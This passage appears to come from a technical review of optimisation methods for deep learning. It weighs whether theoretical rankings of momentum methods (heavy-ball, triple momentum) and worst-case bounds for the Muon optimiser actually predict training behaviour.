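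How algorithms rank depends on the class of functions being optimised. Heavy-ball is the fastest fixed linear method on quadratics, but it can cycle on other functions in S(m, L), the class for which triple momentum has the best rate. Under the one-point conditions, Guille-Escuret and colleagues prove that gradient descent is exactly optimal when there are fewer steps than weights, so no form of momentum can improve the guarantee. They conclude that further assumptions are needed to explain why accelerated methods work in practice. A ranking is therefore useful for deep learning only if there is independent evidence that training losses resemble the class for which it was derived, and the one-point measurements do not provide evidence that favours momentum.

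Work on Muon better supports the defenders. Exact orthogonalisation takes too much computation, so implementations approximate it with a few polynomial iterations. *Beyond the Ideal* (Shulgin, Alrashed and colleagues, 2025) derives a worst-case bound that includes the approximation error. According to the bound, a cruder approximation requires a smaller step size and more momentum. In the paper's experiments with NanoGPT, a small language model, the best step size shifted as the precision changed. The bound correctly predicted which way to move the step size, although it did not predict the loss curve.

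These experiments do not provide a comparable test of algorithms designed with LMI and frequency-domain methods. They do not include triple momentum or robust momentum, and the only loss curves for Martin's learned rule are for small networks on MNIST.
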